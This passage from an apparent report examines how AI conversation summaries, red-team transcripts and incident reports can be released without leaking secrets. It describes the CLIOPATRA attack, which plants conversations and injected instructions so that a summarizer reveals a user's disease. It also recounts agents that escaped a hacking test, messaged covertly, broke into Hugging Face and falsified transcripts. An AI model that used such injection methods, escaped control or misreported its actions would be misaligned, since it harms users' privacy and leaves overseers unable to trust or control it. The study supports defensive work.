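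5. **Audit.** A model grades the title and description from 1 to 5. A 1 means that the text could identify a person or a very small group, and a 2 means that it might identify a particular company, school or community. A 3 could narrow the field to a few thousand people, and a 5 contains only general information. Clio removes clusters graded 1 or 2.

Finally, Clio arranges the remaining clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. The whole process cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices.

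Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that no single step is reliable, and that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are hard to apply to free-text descriptions. They rely on the steps to catch one another's mistakes. In their test on 5,000 conversations, the amount of private information, measured on the same 1-to-5 scale, fell from step to step, and none remained in the final clusters.

A good grade from the auditor is weaker evidence of privacy than a failed attack. The auditor grades only the finished description. It has no facts about particular users, doesn't try to work out who is in the cluster, and has no information on how many of the conversations came from one source. In the adversarial loop, the attacker must make a guess, which the data holder can check against the truth. One example in the auditor's instructions describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts and gets a 5.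 That grade makes sense if thousands of users fit the description, but not if a reader already knows which user it is about.

### Planting test strings

Researchers can test summaries without relying on an auditor's opinion by planting strings in the conversations and searching for them in the output, as Xia and Park did with credentials. Mehta (2026) did this in *CanaryBench* with 3,000 synthetic conversations, 60% of which contained an invented email address, phone number, street address or unusual phrase. Software clustered the conversations and wrote summaries that quoted examples from each cluster. The summaries leaked at least one planted string from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings appeared, since each summary quotes very few conversations, but with real data even one leak would be bad for the person involved.

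Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used pattern matching to delete anything resembling an identifier. None of the planted strings leaked. The rules cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, so they also removed much of what a researcher might want to read.

The clean result is less impressive because Mehta wrote some of the deletion patterns to match the planted strings. Mehta also didn't test the two defenses separately. The size rule alone can't explain the result, because a summary of 25 conversations can still quote private details from one of them. The test provides little evidence about Clio, whose summarizing model receives facets instead of the conversations and is instructed not to reveal private details. Clio already follows Mehta's main recommendation, which is never to quote users in published summaries.

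### CLIOPATRA: an attacker who joins the crowd

Clio's size rule assumes that the other people in a cluster are strangers to one another. Annamalai and colleagues attacked that assumption. Their attacker wants to learn what disease one user mentioned to the chatbot, and already knows the user's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker also knows which models the system uses, can open accounts and start conversations, and can read the published summaries.

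The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that the software puts them in the same cluster. If the minimum cluster size is 50, 49 planted conversations plus the target's will meet it, and without the target's the cluster is dropped. The planted text also instructs the models in the pipeline to include the medical history in the summary. The resulting summary appears to describe 50 conversations, but the attacker knows that 49 of them are fake.

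Annamalai and colleagues ran their own copy of Clio with four families of models, at first without the audit. They used 100 synthetic medical conversations as targets and mixed each with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. A model given the same facts about the target but no summaries guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Disease correct, including fallback guesses | Attacker found a disease in the summary | Share of those found that were correct |
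|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The figures in the first column are higher than those in the second because the attacker used the blind guess when the summaries revealed nothing. Having a language model read the summaries raised the first column further, to 39% for Claude and 81% for Qwen. Claude did best, perhaps because Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for it, but the attacker could still learn the secrets of 17 of the 100 users with certainty.

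The attack gets harder as the dataset grows. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the summaries revealed the disease of 26% of targets among 1,000 other conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's recent studies each covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers argue that even a few definite leaks are a serious breach, which is fair because a low average rate doesn't reduce the harm to the people whose disease is revealed.

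An adapted version of the attack was also used to steal access keys from 100 coding conversations, and it succeeded in 56. But each of those conversations included a request for the chatbot to reproduce the key exactly as written, which probably helped the attack get through the first step.

The auditor did not help. Across the four model families, Annamalai and colleagues collected 163 summaries from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease. The auditor graded none of them 1 or 2 and gave more than half a 5. Replacing it with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no difference. The auditor justified its grades by saying that the summaries had no names or places and that age and gender are common traits. On its own, such a summary might fit many people. It identifies one person only to a reader who knows who else is in the cluster, and the auditor doesn't have that information.

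### Anthropic's reply

Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack, which they had not tried on the live system. They report that the company replied promptly, questioned how feasible the attack was, and acknowledged the general risk. It said it was exploring better filtering at the facet and summary steps and tighter limits on who can use the tool.

In August 2026 Anthropic published data from a pilot in which outside researchers studied Claude conversations through Clio. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) considers an attacker who plants conversations, without naming CLIOPATRA, and concludes that the attack is possible but far too difficult for the reward. Anthropic publishes the dates a study covers only afterwards, so the attacker wouldn't know when to plant the conversations or what question the study would address.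 The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, cluster together and get past the auditor and human reviewers.

Random sampling is the strongest of these obstacles. If a study samples one conversation in 400, the attacker would need to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample. However many the attacker planted, the target's own conversation would still have only a one in 400 chance of being included.

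Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the pilot's summaries for two weeks. They failed to identify any user but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. Unlike the auditor's grades, this test involved actual attacks, but the specialists used only what Anthropic had published and didn't plant any data.

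Annamalai and colleagues find the audit too weak for that reason. They point out that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design before the study runs. They also cite Anthropic's September 2026 threat report as evidence that malicious actors already send huge numbers of conversations to Claude. Anthropic gives reasonable answers to dishonest researchers and planted conversations as separate problems, but says less about a researcher who both helps write the question and plants conversations. Sampling from dates before anyone outside the company knew about the study would remove much of that researcher's advantage.

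### A version with a mathematical guarantee

Urania, a system from Google researchers, produces similar summaries with differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the output. It uses a set of keywords and adds random noise, so a summary may mention a disease that nobody in the cluster has. An attacker who finds a disease in the summary therefore cannot be sure that anyone there does have it.

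Annamalai and two colleagues tested their attack on a worst-case version of Urania in which the keywords were the possible diseases. One of them, Kairouz, also helped develop Urania. With Claude models, 48% of the diseases the attacker extracted were correct at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% on Clio. With Qwen at ε = 50, all of the extracted diseases were correct.

As with DP-Fusion, the formal limit at these settings is too loose to mean much, so the evidence of protection comes from the test. The researchers chose such large values mainly to compare Urania with Clio. Stricter settings should protect better, but Urania already loses considerable utility at loose ones, for example by covering fewer topics. Its guarantee also applies to a single conversation, so someone who discusses the same illness in 20 chats gets less protection.

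Urania had also reported an attack on Clio, which had little success even though the attacker knew every conversation except the target's. That attacker only read Clio's output, while CLIOPATRA's knew much less but did better because it could add its own conversations.

### What safety researchers gain from each

Published conversations let researchers check one another's work and ask questions that the original team didn't think of. Baumann and colleagues list several safety projects that have used SWE-chat. The research organization Transluce found that agents severely evaded monitoring in 1.9% of its sessions and oversold their success in 1.8%. SLEIGHT-Bench, a test of software that monitors agents, used the sessions as examples of ordinary behavior that a monitor should not flag. Both uses need the full record. Baumann and colleagues also compared the code before and after each session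 and found that changes written almost entirely by an agent introduced 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as human-written ones.

Volunteers are not typical users. SWE-chat's users are early adopters of one logging tool. Sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work may also never reach the dataset, which probably makes the agents look more successful than they are.

Summaries cover the ordinary users of a major product, most of whom would never agree to publish their chats. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam, although none of the individual conversations broke the rules. It also found that its safety filters were wrongly flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and missing translations of sexually explicit text. For safety investigations, however, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size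 and the auditor, and authorized staff can trace results back to accounts. Outsiders who receive the protected summaries therefore couldn't repeat the investigation that caught the spammers.

Outside researchers still learn things that they can't learn from public datasets. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, whereas earlier research suggested that they mostly keep such work for themselves.

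But nobody outside can check a summary against the conversations, and a badly worded question can produce a misleading summary. The three groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the text, but some questions that worked there failed on conversations with Claude, which are less casual. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording had misled the model. It also warns that descriptions tend to make conversations sound worse than they were, for example by calling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", and that researchers shouldn't use these descriptions to estimate how common a harm is.

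Summaries are least useful for rare events. Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio can't reveal an isolated case of extreme misuse, because it reports only patterns that many conversations share. Anthropic also withheld descriptions of how users got around Claude's safeguards, which researchers trying to strengthen those safeguards would probably most want to read.

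## Can red-team transcripts and incident reports be released this way?

Companies record many attempts to get around safeguards when they *red-team* a model, which means having people deliberately try to make it misbehave so that the developer can fix what they find. Incident reports cover misbehavior that nobody asked for. A single line from either can contain several kinds of secret, as in this invented entry from a tester's log:

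> On the third try, using the trick that beat the spring model, Dana got Hallworth Bank's assistant to read out Mr Iqbal's home address.

Dana tests models for abuse, and people who do this work may not want strangers to find them. Mr Iqbal is a victim. Anyone could use the trick until the developer fixes the weakness. The bank may be a client that the developer has promised not to name. If Dana had asked how to make a weapon instead, the answer could be dangerous even with every name removed.

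Other details need to stay. "On the third try" shows how easily the assistant gave in. "That beat the spring model" shows that the developer had seen this weakness before and hadn't fixed it, which a regulator would want to know and the developer might prefer to hide. A reasonable public version would be:

> A tester got a customer-service assistant to reveal a customer's home address on the third try, using an approach that had also worked on an earlier model.

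This is enough to learn from and to hold the developer to account, but not enough for a researcher to build a defense against that particular trick.

### How Anthropic prepared 38,961 attacks for release

Anthropic published a large set of red-team transcripts in August 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how 324 paid crowdworkers in the United States tried to make an AI assistant say harmful things. Anthropic told them in advance that it might publish unattributed transcripts, and warned them to leave out personal details about themselves. It then replaced each crowdworker's identity with an arbitrary number. A pattern-matching filter searched for details such as addresses, phone numbers, and passport and social security numbers, and staff checked a sample of the matches by hand. Staff found that the model had invented some of the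 addresses. They could not check other matches, such as social security numbers, so they removed everything the filter had caught.

No one used a model to attack the transcripts before release, which is unsurprising for 2022. In the datasheet, a standard form that documents a dataset, the answer to whether individuals could be identified is "No". That answer looks less safe now. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, and the tester numbers show which transcripts came from the same person. An attacker could collect every detail that one person let slip across hundreds of conversations, or compare the combined text with writing published under a real name. Removing the tester numbers would have protected the testers better, but it would have stopped outsiders from repeating Ganguli and colleagues' check that a few prolific or unusually skilled testers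 had not skewed the results.

The filter may also have removed evidence. The testers made 916 attacks aimed at getting personal information out of the model. According to the datasheet, the filter removed whole entries. If so, the release lost many of the conversations in which those attacks seemed to work, and a researcher using it to count privacy failures would find too few.

The harmful answers stayed in, since they were the reason for collecting the data. Ganguli and colleagues listed the objections: someone could train a harmful model on the transcripts, the attacks might work on products already in use, and people could pick out the worst examples to embarrass the company. The arguments for release were that few other groups could afford to collect such data, since the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000, and that it would help those groups build filters for harmful text.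 After reading a sample and consulting outside academics and people at three other companies, the team decided that the benefits were greater. It also admitted that it wasn't sure how to judge some of the dangerous answers, because that took knowledge of weapons or chemistry. This gap matters more as models improve, because more of their answers to dangerous questions will be correct, and correct answers may do much more harm than wrong ones.

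### What aviation does for people who report mistakes

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, since 1976. The system publishes reports of mistakes without exposing the people who made them. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form. Analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then date-stamp the strip and return it, so NASA no longer has a record of who wrote the report.

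Before a report enters the public database, staff delete the names of people and companies and make other details vaguer. The published version typically gives the month but not the day, a six-hour block instead of the exact time, and "ZZZ" instead of the airport. The returned strip is the reporter's proof of filing. If the FAA finds out about a violation, it will normally waive the penalty for someone who made an honest mistake and filed within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't get this protection.

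Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call a reporting system confidential rather than anonymous when the recipient knows at first who the reporter is. They reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found few reporting systems that try both to learn from incidents and to hold people accountable for them. The two aims conflict because people won't volunteer a mistake to an agency that can fine them for it. Wei and Heim suggest a separate system for each.

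NASA's method would protect an individual engineer at an AI company more than it would protect the company. Replacing an airport's name with "ZZZ" leaves hundreds of possible airports. But a report about an unreleased model escaping from a hacking test could come from perhaps half a dozen developers, and news coverage would probably narrow that to one.

The AI industry's own proposal limits who can read sensitive information instead of redacting it. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It distinguishes voluntary sharing among peers, formal reports to an authority, and the work of containing an incident. Under a March 2025 agreement, members tell one another about model weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities,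 and recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. A company can therefore describe a weakness to other members in much more detail than it could publish. But the public learns nothing from this sharing, and the brief does not address how to sanitize a document for wider release.

The Frontier Model Forum also wants narrow definitions of what companies must report, and voluntary channels for near misses. It argues that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, instead want a wide range of incidents to be reportable before anyone gets hurt. They would ease the burden by letting companies anonymize and aggregate some reports, and by setting clear confidentiality rules.

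### What the law lets a company leave out

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason for redaction, though a company could describe many embarrassing facts as trade secrets.

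Incident reports instead go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the office is to publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year. With so few developers covered, readers may be able to guess which company an entry is about.

The law also covers few incidents. Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even when an incident must be reported, the company must provide little more than the date and a brief summary.

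The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive but, as Arnold and Llerena note, allows them to share it with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models asks signatories to publish summaries of their safety documents where necessary. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

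Officials therefore receive more information than the public under each of these regimes. Neither the Californian nor the EU rules require anyone to test whether the public version reveals what it is supposed to hide.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when its agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that the company had already gone to the police, without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed this on July 21 in a short summary. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still needed to know. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26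 along with a longer technical report, answers many of their questions.

| Question in July | OpenAI's answer in August |
|---|---|
| When did OpenAI notice? | July 19, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| Were there earlier signs? | Yes. In late May a team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant this was |
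| How soon did it tell Hugging Face? | By July 21, a day after it connected its agents to the break-in |
| What pushed the models to do it? | Training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks |
| How did they differ from public models? | They ran with reduced safeguards, and the main one was never meant for release |

Several of these answers embarrass OpenAI, so the account doesn't include only what made the company look good. But OpenAI had reasons to be open, because Hugging Face had its own evidence, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that same week.

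OpenAI gave the unreleased model a placeholder name, "Internal Model 1". To show how agents passed messages through web addresses, OpenAI used an invented example labelled as hypothetical. The invented example works well here because readers only need to understand the method and nobody will rely on the details.

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating separately, under terms set out in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the reasoning, but OpenAI limited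 them to 30 verbatim passages in public to protect its intellectual property. They paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets to distinguish it from the agents' own words. Cuts also hid part of one agent's name and figures on the length of the transcripts. In a passage quoted in a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, the name of a Hugging Face account has been removed, which protects an outsider instead of OpenAI.

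The investigators stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That statement covers only what they investigated, and OpenAI had set a scope that left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. A company can hide more by narrowing the scope than by blacking out words, and redaction marks don't show what the scope left out.

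Delay can harm a victim as much as redaction does. Hugging Face spent days responding without knowing who was behind the attack, and it needed to know that long before anyone needed a polished public account. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of finding out, then published the details five weeks later.

### When the author redacts what embarrasses it

Ganguli and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that red-team data can reveal embarrassing details about a company's system, which gives companies strong reasons not to share it. The adversarial loop doesn't help with this, because the attacker flags only text that reveals too much. If Anthropic's redactor had cut "that beat the spring model" from Dana's log, no attacker would have flagged the cut.

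The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was accurate, and Anthropic's view that the estimate was more likely too high supported it. But readers of the public version could not tell whether the speed-up was 1.2 or 1.97, and only someone who had seen both versions could point that out.

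METR has read unredacted text from Anthropic's risk reports several times. METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and judged the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026 it reviewed the unredacted text of another such report and discussed the redactions in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It had also seen five passages that were left out of the public version of a risk report dated February 2026, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

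The value of such a review depends on its terms. Anthropic could veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, but readers can't know what it would have done with a harsher review. METR had stronger terms the next month. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

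METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without giving away their content. Readers could therefore learn METR's conclusions and how much of the supporting evidence was missing, but they could not check the reasoning. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

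A reviewer chosen and admitted by the company also has reasons to be lenient. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted roughly $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models. Its investigators acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. One LessWrong commenter called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary. The company would then no longer be able to choose the scope of the review, as it can when review is voluntary.

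### A release procedure, as an inference

No published study appears to have tested the two-model loop on red-team transcripts or AI incident reports. The closest evidence comes from agent records, where RedAct hid techniques, and from emails that models redacted under a written policy. The procedure below is therefore an inference from results on other documents, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

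1. **List the secrets and the claims.** Someone lists each secret under one of four headings: a person's identity, dangerous content, an unrepaired weakness or a company secret. Anything that fits none of them stays in. A second list sets out what the reader must still be able to check, such as how often an attack worked and whether the developer already knew about it.
2. **Check the record itself.** Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated in the Hugging Face investigation, so staff should compare a transcript with separate logs before anyone edits it.
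3. **Rewrite and attack.** The redactor rewrites the text, and a different attacker tests it for each kind of secret.
4. **Test what survived.** Another model answers the questions on the second list from the sanitized text alone. Staff then compare its answers with the original.
5. **Show an outsider both versions.** The reviewer sees every cut with its heading, and publishes a statement on whether the missing material would change a reader's conclusions.
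6. **Have a named person decide.** That person can publish the text, delay it, give it to a smaller group or withhold it.

| Secret | Attacker | The text passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, victims and staff | A model with web search that tries to name them | It names nobody whom it couldn't have named without the text |
| Dangerous content | A model that tries to work out the missing instructions, with a specialist to judge the result | The text gives no more help than public sources do |
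| Unrepaired weaknesses | An agent that tries to repeat the failure on an isolated copy of the system | It does no better than an agent without the text |
| Company secrets | A model that answers questions to which the company knows the answers | It scores no higher than a model that hasn't read the text |

Every test in the table compares an attacker that has the document with one that lacks it. The attackers should come from companies other than the redactor's, to reduce shared blind spots, and a refusal to attack should count as a missing result instead of a pass. The attackers also need every public account of the same event. OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face each wrote about the July break-in, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so each could have revealed something the others had left out.

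The test for unrepaired weaknesses can itself be dangerous, since the July break-in began as a test of hacking skills in an environment that OpenAI thought was isolated. A company that can't be sure of its isolation should have a specialist read the text instead of an agent. An unrepaired weakness is also the only one of the four kinds of secret that a repair can remove. If the developer fixes the flaw in three months, it can publish a vague account now and a fuller one then. Names and dangerous instructions stay sensitive, so deleting the passage and publishing a count of similar cases would be safer than paraphrasing it.

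A person can read a single incident report in full, but not 38,961 transcripts. The attackers can rank transcripts by risk, so a person can read the riskiest ones and a random sample of the rest. Even if 299 random transcripts contained no problem, up to 1% of the collection, or about 390 transcripts, could still be unsafe, and one dangerous set of instructions may be enough to make the release a mistake. For a collection that might contain such instructions, limited access for vetted researchers looks better than publication, even if every attacker has failed.

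The person who decides should not work for the team that the document criticizes. If the outside reviewer objects to a cut but the company insists on it, the company should publish the objection with the document.
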